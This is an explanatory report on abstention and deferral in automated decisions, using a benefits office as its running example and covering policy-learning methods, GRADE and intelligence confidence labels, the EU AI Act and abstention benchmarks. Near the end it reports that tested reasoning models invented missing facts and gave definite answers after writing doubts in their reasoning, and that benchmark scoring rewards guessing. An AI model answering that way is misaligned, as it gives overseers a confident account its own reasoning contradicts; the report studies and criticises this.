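The comparison so far assumes that the office can still run the study after adopting the rule, but Hospital B shows how this can fail. If the office moves every claimant to the new rule on the same day, it has nobody left to compare them with. Without a study to prompt a reversal, the office would keep the rule for good, with an expected total of 14. Waiting still yields 23, so it is better even if a reversal is free.

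A randomised rollout like Hospital A's avoids the problem. If the office draws lots and moves half of its claimants to the new rule, it gains an expected 1.4 in the first year and 24.4 in total. Any reversal would then affect only half of the claimants. If this halves the cost, the rollout beats waiting as long as a full reversal would cost less than 7.

Sometimes an office can learn only by using the new rule, perhaps because claimants change how they report their earnings once it applies. The office then learns nothing by waiting, and if it adopts the rule a year later on the same evidence, it gets 11.2 instead of 14. The OECD lists the chance to learn as a condition for quasi-option value, along with uncertainty and irreversibility. When the office can learn only through use, the best plan is to adopt the rule with a review, unless a reversal costs more than 29.5. In that case, it is better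 to adopt the rule permanently without the study.

A study planned for after adoption may also never be finished. If it is finished with probability *s*, the office pays only for a finished study, and reversal is free, then adopting with a review is worth 14 + 11.8 × *s*. Assuming the study is certain to be finished when the office waits for it, adopting with a review beats waiting only if *s* is above 76%. Approval records show how often promised studies are finished.

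### Changing a rule only where the data support it

A real office rarely has an estimate as simple as 60%. It may have records from its old rule and none from the new one. *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2021) studies this problem using a risk assessment that judges in Dane County, Wisconsin, see before they decide on an arrestee's release. Part of the assessment gives people points for factors such as a pending charge or earlier convictions, and flags anyone with four or more points as having an elevated risk of new violent crime.

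In an experiment, one judge saw the assessment in 948 of 1,891 cases, chosen at random. This compares the existing rule with no assessment. It can't directly test a different rule, because the existing one always flagged people with five points and never those with three.

Ben-Michael and colleagues first estimate the existing rule's performance directly from the data. For people whom a new rule would treat differently, they work out the range of effects that fit the data. To keep this range narrow enough to be useful, they assume a limit on how much the effect can change from one score to the next. They then choose the rule with the best worst-case result within the range. The existing rule has no unknown effects, so a new rule replaces it only if it does better even in the worst case.

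They assign each flag a harm of 1, because it may lead a judge to detain someone. If a new violent crime is between 1 and 11 times as bad as a flag, the method raises the threshold from four points to six, which would remove 95% of the flags. At 11 times or more, it keeps the threshold at four. The evidence is the same in both cases, but giving violent crime more weight makes the worst case of raising the threshold too bad to accept. For a separate rule on when to recommend cash bail, the data were too noisy to justify any change.

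This caution can miss some of the possible gains. In a constructed example where the treatment helped everyone, the safe rule extended it to only some of the people who had gone without. That improved welfare by 2.5%, compared with 4.2% if everyone had been treated. "Safe" here means no worse on average than the existing rule, which may be bad, and the guarantee holds only if the true effects lie within the assumed range. The crime example also used 80% confidence intervals, so it allowed a fair amount of statistical error.

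In *Policy Learning with Abstention*, Sawarni, Jin and colleagues (2025) consider data in which similar people received different treatments. They use one part of the data to find the policy that seems best and others that do nearly as well. When these policies disagree about a person, the new policy can abstain, and that person gets whatever existing practice prescribes. They then use the rest of the data to estimate how much this combined policy improves on existing practice, and adopt it only if the lower end of the estimate's confidence interval is above zero.

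In their simulations, this procedure picked a policy worse than the existing one at most 5% of the time, as intended. A simpler method without abstention did better with 500 records or fewer, but with 1,000 or more, this procedure found improvements more often and gained more from them.

Claxton would object to the test. Suppose the office estimates that the new earnings rule gains 2.8 a year, with a standard error of 2. The lower end of a one-sided 95% interval is 2.8 − 1.645 × 2, or about −0.5. Because this is below zero, the office would keep the old rule under Sawarni and colleagues' test, but Claxton would adopt the new one. The test makes more sense for an office that has promised claimants not to leave them worse off, or one that doesn't fully trust its own estimates.

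Sawarni and colleagues also show how abstaining can protect against distribution shift. Suppose outcomes may have moved by up to α since someone collected the data. In the worst case, committing to one treatment loses the full α, but choosing between the two at random loses only half of it. Random choice is therefore the better hedge whenever the estimated difference between the treatments is smaller than α. (This is a different kind of abstention from keeping the existing practice, and claimants might not enjoy hearing about it.)

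### When the direction of an effect is uncertain

Sawarni and colleagues assume that the data include every fact that influenced both who got a treatment and how things turned out. Caseworkers' decisions often break this assumption. Suppose half of the tenants in arrears received a hardship payment, and 74% of them kept their homes, compared with 78% of those who weren't paid. An AI system that relied only on these figures would recommend ending the payments. But the caseworkers had paid the people who sounded most desperate on the phone, and the files don't record how anyone sounded. This missing fact is a hidden confounder, meaning that it affected both the payment and the outcome, and it could make a helpful payment look harmful.

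Ghoummaid and Shalit (2024), in *When to Act and When to Ask*, set a limit, Λ, on the factor by which such hidden facts could raise or lower the odds that somebody received the treatment. At Λ = 1 there is no hidden confounding. At Λ = 1.5, a recorded 50% chance of payment could really be from 40% to 60%, depending on how the tenant sounded.

For the hardship payments, a Λ of 1.5 means that between 67.5% and 78.3% of tenants would keep their homes if everyone were paid, and between 72.5% and 81.7% if nobody were. The payments could therefore lower the share by up to 14 percentage points or raise it by up to 6. Under what Ghoummaid and Shalit call the Bounds Policy, which others had used before them, the system recommends an action only if this range lies entirely on one side of zero. Here the range includes zero, so the system refers the decision to a caseworker. With these figures, the range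 includes zero once Λ exceeds about 1.18, so even a mild hidden influence is enough to undermine the recommendation to end the payments.

More files of the same kind won't settle the matter, just as they wouldn't for the cleaner's double wage.

Researchers can't measure Λ directly from the data either, so they usually estimate it by checking how strongly the recorded facts influence treatment. Ghoummaid and Shalit add that an office can adjust Λ to get the number of referrals it wants. This is practical, but a Λ chosen to suit the number of caseworkers is no longer an estimate of how strongly the hidden facts influence treatment.

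The Bounds Policy refers every uncertain case, even if caseworkers handle that kind of case badly. Ghoummaid and Shalit therefore adapt learning to defer, and calculate the losses from these ranges because nobody knows the right answers. The loss for an action is the best result the other action could have had minus the worst result this one could have. In the example, the loss is 81.7 − 67.5 = 14.2 points for paying and 78.3 − 72.5 = 5.8 for withholding. The cautious version of their loss for referral is the worst result the opposite of the caseworker's choice could have had minus the result the caseworker got. That is 72.5 − 74 = −1.5 for tenants who were paid and 67.5 − 78 = −10.5 for the others. The average is −6, so referral has the lowest loss.

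They prove that, under certain assumptions, this combination of system and expert does better than either alone, and they tested it on synthetic and partly synthetic data. But if the office closes its phone line, a caseworker has only the file the system already used, so the main reason for referring the case to her disappears.

### Rejecting, waiting or approving on conditions

The table applies each approach to the choice between an existing rule and a new one. The entry on conditional approval under the threshold rule is an interpretation, because Srivastava and Sah mention compensating controls but don't say how these affect the threshold.

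| Approach | Reject | Abstain | Approve on conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence threshold | The evidence for keeping the old rule passes its own threshold | Neither rule passes | Limits on scope lower the stakes, and the evidence passes the lower threshold |
| Expected net benefit | The new rule's expected benefit is negative; a study may still be worthwhile | Never; the office uses whichever rule looks better | The expected benefit is positive, and a study is worth its cost |
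| Irreversibility | The expected benefit is negative, and no affordable study could change that | Reversal is expensive, or adoption would prevent a useful study | Reversal is cheap, and the study can go ahead |
| Safe policy learning | No separate option: the old rule stays | The old rule stays wherever the data don't support a change | The new rule applies only where the data support it |
| Deferral under hidden confounding | The whole range of effects is below zero | The range includes zero, so a person decides | Not part of the method |

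Safe policy learning keeps the old rule both when the new one is harmful and when nobody knows whether it is. Because the outcome is the same in both cases, the office has to record rejections and abstentions separately here too.

At a 60% chance of success, the approaches can lead to the same decision if a reversal costs less than 7 and the study is sure to happen. Claxton's argument and Arrow and Fisher's argument both favour adopting the rule with a review. A manager who requires 80% confidence for a permanent change might accept less for a one-year trial on half the claimants.

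Claxton and a manager with an 80% threshold disagree most when no study is possible. Claxton would still adopt the new rule, for an expected gain of 14 over five years. The manager would keep the old rule for all five years and gain no new evidence in that time.

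## Standards and laws: how confidence labels and abstention conditions are written

Doctors who write medical guidelines, like the benefits managers, often have weak evidence and no better study on the way. Many use GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation), a method endorsed by over 110 guideline organisations, according to *How to recognize a trustworthy clinical practice guideline*. A GRADE panel gives each recommendation two labels, one for the certainty of the evidence and one for the strength of the advice.

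### Certainty of evidence and strength of recommendation

The certainty can be high, moderate, low or very low. Randomised trials start at high and observational studies at low. BMJ Best Practice's *What is GRADE?* lists five reasons to lower the grade:

- Risk of bias: the researchers ran the studies in a way that could distort the results.
- Imprecision: the studies had too few patients to pin down the effect.
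- Inconsistency: the studies disagree with each other.
- Indirectness: the patients, treatments or outcomes differ from the ones the panel is asking about.
- Publication bias: unwelcome results may have stayed in a drawer.

A panel can also raise the grade, for example when the effect is very large or grows with the dose. If the benefits office used GRADE, its evidence from past appeals would start at low. The grade would drop further if the claimants who appeal differ from those who don't.

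*Assessing certainty of evidence*, from Australia's National Health and Medical Research Council (NHMRC), explains that how certain a panel needs to be depends on the decision. Suppose the evidence shows that a treatment prevents between 20 and 60 deaths per 1,000 patients. That estimate is precise enough for a panel that would recommend the treatment if it prevented at least 10 deaths per 1,000, but not for a panel that wants at least 40.

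Andrews, Guyatt and colleagues (2013), in *GRADE guidelines*, define the strength of a recommendation as the degree of confidence that a treatment's desirable effects outweigh its undesirable ones. A panel makes a strong recommendation if it believes all or almost all informed people would make the same choice, and a weak one if it believes most would but a substantial number would not. Policymakers can turn a strong recommendation into a general policy in most situations. With a weak one, they need a wider debate first, and doctors need to spend more time finding out what the patient wants.

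The label for the strength of a recommendation often doesn't match the label for the quality of its evidence. The GRADE Working Group's *GRADE Handbook* gives the example of patients who have had a blood clot and must decide whether to stay on warfarin long term. Good trials show that the drug prevents further clots but causes bleeding. The recommendation is weak despite the high-quality evidence, because patients weigh clots, bleeding and inconvenience differently. The evidence for rapid antibiotics in sepsis is low-quality because no trial has compared rapid with delayed treatment, but a panel would very likely recommend them strongly.

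Some panels call weak recommendations "conditional", partly because readers confuse a weak recommendation with weak evidence. A conditional recommendation in GRADE depends on things like the patient's preferences or the hospital's resources. Unlike conditional approval, it doesn't have to come with monitoring or an end date.

### When a panel holds back

GRADE's closest equivalent to conditional approval is a recommendation to use a treatment only in research. Andrews and colleagues set three conditions for it: the evidence is too weak to recommend the treatment, further research could greatly reduce the uncertainty, and that research is worth its cost. The panel should specify what the researchers need to find out, and it can add a strong recommendation against using the treatment outside research.

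This option avoids the risks of a flat rejection, which might discourage research on a promising treatment, and of early approval, which might spread a harmful one and leave too few patients willing to join a trial. For example, premature recommendations led doctors to give pregnant women diethylstilbestrol to prevent miscarriages, and some of their children later developed cancer or fertility problems.

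A panel can also decline to make a recommendation. Andrews and colleagues want it to state whether it did so because the evidence is too weak or because the benefits and harms are too closely balanced. They also describe a rarer situation in which patients' reactions differ so much that a typical preference means little. For example, adults with thalassaemia major, a severe inherited anaemia, may be able to have a transplant that could cure them but carries an early risk of death of about 33%. The only sensible advice may be to discuss the transplant with a doctor.

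The US Preventive Services Task Force, which assesses screening and other preventive care, gives a service a D when it recommends against it and issues an "I statement" when there isn't enough evidence to weigh the benefits against the harms. In the terms used for the benefits office, a D is a rejection and an I statement is an abstention. Andrews and colleagues mention the Task Force's example of checking skin by eye for cancer. A doctor who reads the I statement as "don't do this" is mistaking a lack of evidence for evidence against the check.

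The Task Force acknowledges that doctors find these statements frustrating, since they still have to tell the patient something. Neumann and Schünemann argue that panels must always make a recommendation, because otherwise the decision falls to clinicians and patients, who have less time, fewer resources and less information than the panel. They add that a conditional recommendation based on sparse evidence doesn't prevent further research.

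Their argument is convincing when the panel knows more than its readers. In the benefits office, the caseworker may know more than the AI system, because only the caseworker can phone the employer.

### Strong advice on weak evidence

Under the current rules in *Core GRADE 7* (Guyatt, 2025), panels generally make strong recommendations only when certainty is high or moderate. When certainty is low, they make conditional recommendations in all but special circumstances, because a panel that doesn't know how large the benefits and harms are can rarely be sure which is larger.

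The GRADE Working Group has identified five exceptions. MAGICapp's *When to make strong recommendations based upon low or very low confidence* describes them as situations where a panel would have little to regret if later evidence proved it wrong. *Strong recommendations from low certainty evidence* (Chong, Sharp and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of each.

| Situation | Strong recommendation | Example |
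|---|---|---|
| The illness is life-threatening, and weak evidence suggests a benefit | For the treatment | Oseltamivir for avian influenza |
| Weak evidence suggests two options work equally well, and one is clearly safer or cheaper | For the safer or cheaper option | Treating a stomach infection instead of giving radiotherapy for an early lymphoma |
| The benefit is uncertain and the harm is well established | Against the treatment | Azathioprine with prednisone for a lung-scarring disease |
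| Strong evidence shows two options work equally well, but one may be more harmful | Against the possibly harmful option | Some newer blood thinners in pregnancy |
| The benefit is modest, and weak evidence suggests a possible catastrophe | Against the treatment | Testosterone for men with prostate cancer |

These exceptions follow the same logic as Chow's rule with unequally weighted errors. When one error is much worse than the other, weak evidence can justify a firm answer. A benefits office could use the third exception to advise strongly against stopping a tenant's payments when the saving is doubtful and she would certainly fall into rent arrears.

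Panels often make strong recommendations on weak evidence, even though these are described as exceptions. Chong and colleagues examined 151 strong recommendations in eight Irish national guidelines and found that 96 (64%) were based on evidence of low or very low certainty or on no studies. Earlier analyses found 12% in UpToDate, an electronic medical textbook, 32% in a set of critical care guidelines, 47% in infectious disease guidelines and over 50% in World Health Organization guidelines.

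Half of the Irish guidelines concerned emergencies, where trials are scarce and waiting can be fatal, which makes the figure less alarming. Chong and colleagues could match roughly seven in ten of the 78 recommendations with low or very low certainty to one of the five exceptions (55 in their text, 57 in their table). Most of the others were about local procedures, such as which organisation is responsible for a process. But the researchers did this matching themselves, afterwards, and none of the guidelines had named an exception.

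The share that fits an exception also varies widely. In *Comprehensive consideration of multiple determinants from evidence to recommendations in guidelines*, reviewers judged 91 of 104 such recommendations appropriate in guidelines that used GRADE, but only 19 of 504 in guidelines on traditional Chinese medicine.

Chong and colleagues couldn't determine the panels' motives, but they cite earlier work in which panel members worried that doctors would ignore conditional recommendations. An AI supplier has the same incentive to make its product sound firm. An office could require a supplier that attaches a firm recommendation to weak evidence to name the exception, so that a caseworker can check it.

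### Likelihood and confidence in intelligence reports

US intelligence analysts also use two labels, but for a different pair of things. Their rules are in Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203), *Analytic Standards*, issued by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI). The 2015 version, which is current apart from later technical amendments, assigns percentages to seven expressions of likelihood: almost no chance (1–5%), very unlikely (5–20%), unlikely (20–45%), roughly even chance (45–55%), likely (55–80%), very likely (80–95%) and almost certain (95–99%).

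Confidence describes the basis for an estimate, such as the quantity and quality of the sources and how well the analyst understands the topic. Analysts must not state a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. Reports should also explain what causes the uncertainty and, where appropriate, list signs that would change the judgement. ODNI also limits abstention by saying that analysts should not avoid difficult judgements just to lower their risk of being wrong.

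The directive gives numbers for likelihood but doesn't define high, moderate or low confidence. This has caused trouble for years, according to NIU (2024), a paper that the National Intelligence University wrote in 2019 and ODNI released in 2024. The agencies mostly agreed on the three levels but not on the criteria for them, and "moderate" seemed to have become the default. Senior readers complained that they couldn't follow sentences containing both a likelihood and a confidence level, and the 2015 rule against such sentences didn't end the confusion.

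NIU also points out that the two labels are not independent. An analyst can reasonably write that Sylvania will probably invade Freedonia tomorrow and express moderate confidence in this judgment. But it makes no sense to call the invasion almost certain with low confidence, because an analyst whose sources are that poor has no grounds for near certainty.

### One "high confidence", two different cases

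Suppose the benefits office's screen shows "Stop the payment: high confidence" next to the cleaner's name. The label means the system estimates an 83% chance that she has lost her right to the top-up. If that estimate comes from 1,000 old files with a double wage, and the office found that 830 of those people had lost their right, the true rate is probably between 81% and 85%. If it comes from only 12 such files, 10 of them with that result, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 95%.

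At the costs used earlier, the office refers anyone whose chance of being eligible is between 7.5% and 40%. With 1,000 files, the cleaner's chance is between 15% and 19%, so referring her is the best choice across that range. With 12 files, it is between 5% and 45%, so any of the three choices could be best. The office should still refer her based on the central estimate, but it also has a good reason to check more old files, because they might show that most claims like hers don't need a reviewer.

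NIU's point about Sylvania also applies here. A common correction for small samples adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure. It lowers 10 out of 12 (83%) to 11 out of 14 (79%), but leaves 830 out of 1,000 at about 83%. Under the office's 80% rule, the system would abstain on the small sample and answer on the large one.

The small-sample version, written in the style of ICD 203, would read: "The claimant has likely lost her right to the top-up. Confidence in this estimate is low, because it is based on 12 files and the payroll feed does not show the month she worked." The caseworker can also see from this that she should ask the employer which month the claimant worked. Experiments can test whether caseworkers read such labels as intended.

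### Labels proposed for AI outputs

*Toward AI epidemiology* (Tempest-Walters, 2025) proposes labels for AI advice to professionals such as doctors and lenders. A second AI model grades each piece of advice as high, medium or low on three scales. Policy alignment is how well the conclusion fits the institution's rules. Evidential alignment is how well the evidence supports the factual claims behind the conclusion. Risk level is how much harm a wrong conclusion could do. If either alignment score is medium or low, the professional gets a prompt to review the advice.

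In one of Tempest-Walters's examples, an AI system recommends rejecting a mortgage application because the applicant has a short work history. The recommendation follows the lender's policy, but research shows that a short work history predicts default only weakly after controlling for income stability. The advice therefore scores high on policy and low on evidence, and a single combined score could have hidden the weak evidence.

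The lowest evidence grade covers both claims that the evidence contradicts and claims that it doesn't support. A lender might want to reject the first kind and investigate the second, but the grade doesn't distinguish them. In the cleaner's case, the payroll feed fully supports the claim that she received two wages in March, so the judge could grade the evidence as high even though the fact that matters is missing.

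The scheme has had one small test. Tempest-Walters used 19 fictional rheumatology cases, each with one treatment plan from a board of specialists, one from GPT-3.5 and one from GPT-4. Both models are long out of date. Gemini 2.5 Pro graded all 57 plans twice, giving the same policy grade both times for 84% of them and the same evidence grade for 81%. The judge was fairly consistent, but this agreement doesn't show whether its grades were correct.

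The results show some sign of that. On a scale from 1 to 3, the specialists averaged 1.95 for evidence and GPT-4 averaged 2.11. Tempest-Walters attributes this to the specialists' brief explanations and to the judge's only source, a guideline that didn't cover all the evidence the specialists relied on. Nobody has yet compared the grades with those of an independent expert panel or with patient outcomes. A revised version of the proposal, accepted by the journal *AI & Society* in July 2026, still lists both comparisons as future work.

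Sarker (2026), in *A Mathematical Framework for Legacy, Governance, and Decision Integrity in Enterprise AI*, proposes a rule for deciding which recommendations an organisation can carry out automatically. It uses separate scores from 0 to 1 for confidence *C*, impact *I* (how serious the consequences could be) and authority, which covers whether the sources are official, current and valid in the right jurisdiction. Decision risk is

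*R* = *I* × (1 − *C*).

The organisation automates a decision only if the system's confidence and its sources' authority are high enough, and the impact and risk are low enough. If the sources lack authority or contradict each other, the system must escalate the case or abstain, however confident it is. In the benefits office, this rule would stop a system from deciding a case using last year's earnings limit, even if it were 99% confident.

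In Sarker's simulation, the minimum confidence is 0.75 and the maximum risk is 0.10. If the office rated the loss of €640 as an impact of 0.7, the risk in the cleaner's case would be 0.7 × 0.17 = 0.119. This is above the maximum, so her case would go to a person even though the 83% confidence is above the minimum. At the same confidence, a €40 correction with an impact of 0.2 would have a risk of 0.034 and could go through automatically if the sources are good enough.

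The separation is incomplete, because Sarker calculates *C* from the model's calibration, the authority of the sources, the quality of the data and whether a person has checked the case. *C* therefore combines likelihood with the quality of the evidence, whereas ICD 203 keeps the two separate.

The rule has been tested only in a simulation, with 200 rounds of 10,000 invented decisions. Sarker compared it with a simpler rule that used only the model's confidence and automated the same share of cases, about 44%. The error rate among automated decisions was 8.8% with the new rule and 12.3% with the simpler one. But in the simulation, the chance of an error was exactly 1 − *C*, and only the new rule used *C*, so it was almost bound to do better. Sarker says that the error process was assumed and that the results don't show how the rule would perform in practice.

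### What the law and the NIST framework require

Article 14(4) of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can, "as appropriate and proportionate", decide in any particular situation not to use the system or to "disregard, override or reverse" its output, and interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure. Overseers must also be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly and stay aware of the temptation to rely on it too much.

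The high-risk list includes systems that public authorities use to decide who is entitled to benefits, but the duties don't apply yet. They were due to begin in August 2026. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026), the EU has moved the start date to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

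Article 14(4) gives the caseworker a way to reject a recommendation, but it contains no confidence threshold for doing so. It doesn't require the system itself to abstain, and it doesn't settle whether the cleaner's payment continues while somebody checks. A separate article obliges the office to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them, but sets no minimum time per case. (Some laws on AI in health insurance are more specific and reserve certain denials for a clinician.)

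Under NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, organisations rank documented risks by impact, likelihood and available resources, then plan and document responses to the high-priority ones. They should show that a system can fail safely, particularly when it operates beyond the limits of its knowledge. If a system poses an unacceptable risk, for instance because severe harm is already occurring, they should stop developing and using it until they can manage that risk.

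The framework comes closer than Article 14(4) to requiring abstention, since giving no recommendation is one way to fail safely. But NIST states that the framework "does not prescribe risk tolerance". One office could reject a 2% rate of wrongful stops as too high, another could accept 15%, and both could be following the framework. That flexibility is sensible for a document that covers uses from spam filters to surgery, but it leaves each organisation to write its own thresholds.

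### A complete abstention condition

The benefits office could write the following condition for double wages. The numbers come from the invented costs used earlier, and another office would need its own figures.

| Element | Rule |
|---|---|
| Trigger | The payroll feed shows two or more wages from one employer in the same month, and together they exceed the earnings limit |
| Measure | Proof of the month worked, from a wage slip or the employer; and the estimated chance that the claimant is still eligible |
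| Threshold | Without proof for every wage, the system gives no recommendation. With proof, it recommends a stop if the chance is below 7.5%, recommends continuing if it is above 40%, and otherwise abstains |
| Fallback | The full payment continues while the specialist in irregular earnings phones the employer and asks the claimant for her wage slips |
| Time limit | Ten working days from the day the feed arrives; then the supervisor decides on the evidence in the file |
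| Responsible person | The specialist, with a named deputy; the supervisor after the deadline; the head of the office for any change to the rule |
| Evidence that lifts it | For one claim, the missing proof. For the whole rule, a payroll feed that includes the month worked, or a successful test on 100 claims |

The first threshold doesn't depend on the system's confidence, so raising the cleaner's 83% to 99% wouldn't make up for a missing month.

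After ten days, the supervisor can no longer refer the case and must choose between stopping and continuing payment. The break-even point is a one-in-nine chance, about 11%, that the cleaner is eligible. The supervisor should estimate her chance from double-wage claims the specialist has checked recently, because an employer's new pay date can make the system's figure useless. Even the system's figure of 17% is above the break-even point, so the cleaner keeps her money. The office then records her case as undecided, not as a rejected recommendation to stop payment.

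For the test, the system keeps making recommendations on double wages without proof, but only the head of the office can see them. The specialist checks 100 claims that the system would have stopped. If no more than two of these claimants are eligible, the office can lift the condition. If 7.5% of all the claimants the system would stop were eligible, it would pass this test less than 2% of the time. This arrangement is much like recommending a treatment only in research. If a large employer moves its pay date, the condition applies again until the office repeats the test.

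The office also has to limit the specialist's queue. If she can clear 60 cases in ten working days and 150 arrive, 90 will miss the deadline before anyone has phoned the employer.

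## Tests of models: whether AI systems can tell when to abstain

The abstention condition for double wages works because somebody in the office knew that the payroll feed leaves out the month worked. Nobody can write such a rule for a gap they haven't noticed, so in other cases the office depends on the system to detect its own weak answers. Researchers test this ability in two main ways. Some rank a system's answers by confidence and check whether accuracy rises when the system withholds the least confident ones. Others ask language models questions that have no good answer and count how often the models decline to answer.

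### When withholding answers raises accuracy

Suppose the office raises its confidence threshold from 80% to 90%. The system then withholds a band of claims that it used to answer. Doku (2026), in *The Confidence Gate Theorem*, a preprint, gives the exact condition under which such a change can never make the remaining answers less accurate. Let *A* be the accuracy of all the answers before the change, *B* the accuracy of the withheld band, *R* the accuracy of the answers that remain, and *w* the band's share of the original answers. Then

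*A* = (1 − *w*) × *R* + *w* × *B*.

Withholding a band of low-confidence answers lowers accuracy if the band is more accurate than the cases ranked above it, taken together. Otherwise, the remaining answers are at least as accurate as they were with the band included, so withholding it helps or makes no difference. Withholding low-confidence answers is therefore safe at every threshold if and only if no band is more accurate than the cases ranked above it, taken together.

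A system can violate this condition even when its overall figures look good. The office's system answers 800 claims and gets 40 wrong. Suppose 300 of those answers have confidence between 80% and 90%, and 9 of them (3%) are wrong. The other 500 have higher confidence, but 31 of them (6.2%) are wrong, perhaps because an employer changed its pay date and the system misreads the resulting double wages with high confidence. A threshold of 90% would send 300 more claims to reviewers and raise the selective risk from 5% to 6.2%.

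Doku admits that the condition is simple and amounts to requiring that higher confidence go with better results. It is useful as a check that an office can run on past cases before it sets a threshold. In one of his own tests, on data from the advertising company Criteo, Doku used the check to find a fault in his confidence score. He had scored website visits by how likely they were to end in a purchase or similar result, using weights he had set by hand. Visits in the lowest band succeeded more often than those in the middle band (9.31% against 6.92%). He fixed this by replacing his weights with a standard statistical model that used the same facts about each visit. Success rates then rose from the lowest band to the highest, at 4.79%, 7.56% and 14.48%.

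### Missing data and outdated data

Doku's clearest success came from MIMIC-IV, a database of hospital records, where his system sorted 10,000 hospital stays into 12 care pathways. The system's confidence depended on how far the best pathway was ahead of the second-best and how much of the relevant evidence the record contained.

| Minimum confidence | Coverage | Accuracy of the answers given |
|---|---|---|
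| None | 100% | 34.8% |
| 0.2 | 84% | 38.7% |
| 0.4 | 23% | 64.3% |
| 0.6 | 8% | 86.4% |
| 0.8 | 3% | 93.0% |
| 0.95 | 0.9% | 98.6% |

Accuracy rose at every step, so the ranking was sound. But the system was weak. It reached 86.4% accuracy at 8% coverage, which leaves 92 of every 100 stays to someone else. The last row is based on about 90 stays. An algorithm found the 12 pathways by grouping the records, so a correct answer does not mean a correct treatment decision.

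His other main test used 100,000 film ratings from the MovieLens website. The system learned from earlier ratings and predicted later ones. It assigned higher confidence to a prediction if the earlier ratings included many by that user and many of that film. The table gives the typical error in stars (the root-mean-square error, which counts large misses more heavily) for this method and two others.

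| Predictions withheld | By number of past ratings | By disagreement among five models | At random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.027 | 1.024 | 1.027 |
| 5% | 1.023 | 1.014 | 1.028 |
| 10% | 1.021 | 1.008 | 1.026 |
| 15% | 1.028 | 1.003 | 1.024 |
| 20% | 1.034 | 1.004 | 1.025 |
| 25% | 1.035 | 1.001 | 1.028 |

With the first method, the error fell until the system had withheld 10% of its predictions, then rose above its starting level. Doku explains this by distinguishing two sources of uncertainty. One is missing data, as with a new user. When he tested the system only on users it had never seen, withholding predictions about rarely rated films reduced the error at every step, from 1.057 to 1.012. The other is a change in the world. Predictions for a user with hundreds of old ratings seem safe, but her taste may have changed, which the number of ratings doesn't show.

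Recalibrating the system, by using recent ratings to re-estimate its accuracy at each confidence level, didn't help. With 15% of predictions withheld, the error averaged 1.032 after recalibration and 1.028 without it. The problem was how the predictions were ranked, and recalibration moves the threshold without changing the ranking. Ranking predictions by how recently the user and the film had last had a rating worked better, with an error of 1.018 at 25% withheld. Adding the counts of past ratings to this ranking made it worse again.

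All these differences are small. The first method's best and worst figures differ by 0.014 stars, and random withholding alone moved the error by 0.004. Doku also acknowledges that his evidence for the failure comes mainly from this one dataset and that he has not run an experiment on a live system.

The explanation fits the benefits office. After the employer moves its pay date, thousands of old double-wage files support the wrong answer. If the office measured confidence by the number of similar files, it would be most confident about these claims. Disagreement among five models was the best signal in Doku's test, but five models trained on the same old files could easily make the same mistake.

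An office could instead train a second system to spot the first one's mistakes, which Doku also tried. Given one prediction with a large error and one without, his detector picked the one with the large error about 71% of the time on the ratings it had learned from and about 62% of the time on later ratings. Guessing would give 50%. The share of predictions with large errors rose from 5% to 14% between the earlier and later ratings.

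### Questions without a good answer

The systems in these tests produce a score that engineers can compare with a threshold. A language model that writes its recommendation in prose may instead have to recognise from the question that it lacks information it needs. In a typical case, a dog owner asks how much of a drug to give at 5 mg per kilogram but doesn't mention the dog's weight.

Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, took this example as the starting point for a large test. They assembled 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, mixed with answerable ones, and put them to 20 language models. They sorted the questions into six kinds:

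- Nobody knows the answer.
- The question assumes something false.
- The answer may have changed since the model's training.
- The answer depends on personal opinion.
- The background information lacks a necessary detail.
- The user's intention is unclear.

The cleaner's file belongs to the fifth kind. Kirichenko and colleagues created more questions of this kind by taking existing maths and science problems and deleting everything before the final question.

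A response counted as an abstention if it avoided a definite answer, for instance by expressing uncertainty, asking for clarification, or answering only part of the question. A smaller language model, Llama 3.1 8B, judged whether each response met this definition, and it agreed with human labels on 88% of a sample. The main score is recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstained. A model that never answered anything would have perfect recall, so the tests also measured precision, the share of abstentions that were appropriate. Precision was generally high, so the models' main fault was answering when they should have abstained.

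Recall ranged from almost perfect on one set of questions with no known answer to almost zero on MediQ, a set of medical questions with missing details. Average recall was nearly the same for three sizes of Llama model, with 8 billion, 70 billion and 405 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

Kirichenko and colleagues tested two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B and s1, which developers had trained to work through a problem in writing before answering. These models abstained 24% less on average than the ordinary models they were built from, and they abstained less even in maths and science, the subjects this training is meant to improve. They often made up information missing from the question. Some wrote in their reasoning that they were unsure, then gave a definite answer. Allowing more reasoning made the models more accurate on answerable problems but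 generally worse at abstaining.

The last point matters most for an office, because a caseworker who sees only the final recommendation would miss a doubt that the model had already written down. But the comparison covers only two pairs of models, and an automated judge with an error rate of 12% could score long reasoned answers differently from short ones. A carefully written instruction to the model also improved abstention, although Kirichenko and colleagues doubt that it repairs the underlying weakness. The models they tested, such as GPT-4o, o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, are several generations old, so the benchmark's published scores are not a guide to how current models behave.

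### Why a model might learn to guess

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, blame part of the problem on how developers score their models. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing never scores worse than abstaining. A model with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 points on average if it guesses and zero if it abstains. Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave partial credit at most. Developers choose training methods and models by such scores, so over time they favour models that guess.

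Guessing also has a cause in the first stage of training, when a language model learns to predict the next word in a huge body of text. The model can learn spelling this way because spelling follows patterns, but it can't work out a stranger's birthday from patterns. Kalai and colleagues show that, under simplifying assumptions, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong after this stage. Later training is supposed to remove such errors, but right-or-wrong scoring rewards guessing. Kalai and colleagues regard the errors as avoidable, since a program with a fixed list of answers and a calculator could output "I don't know" to everything else and never invent a fact.

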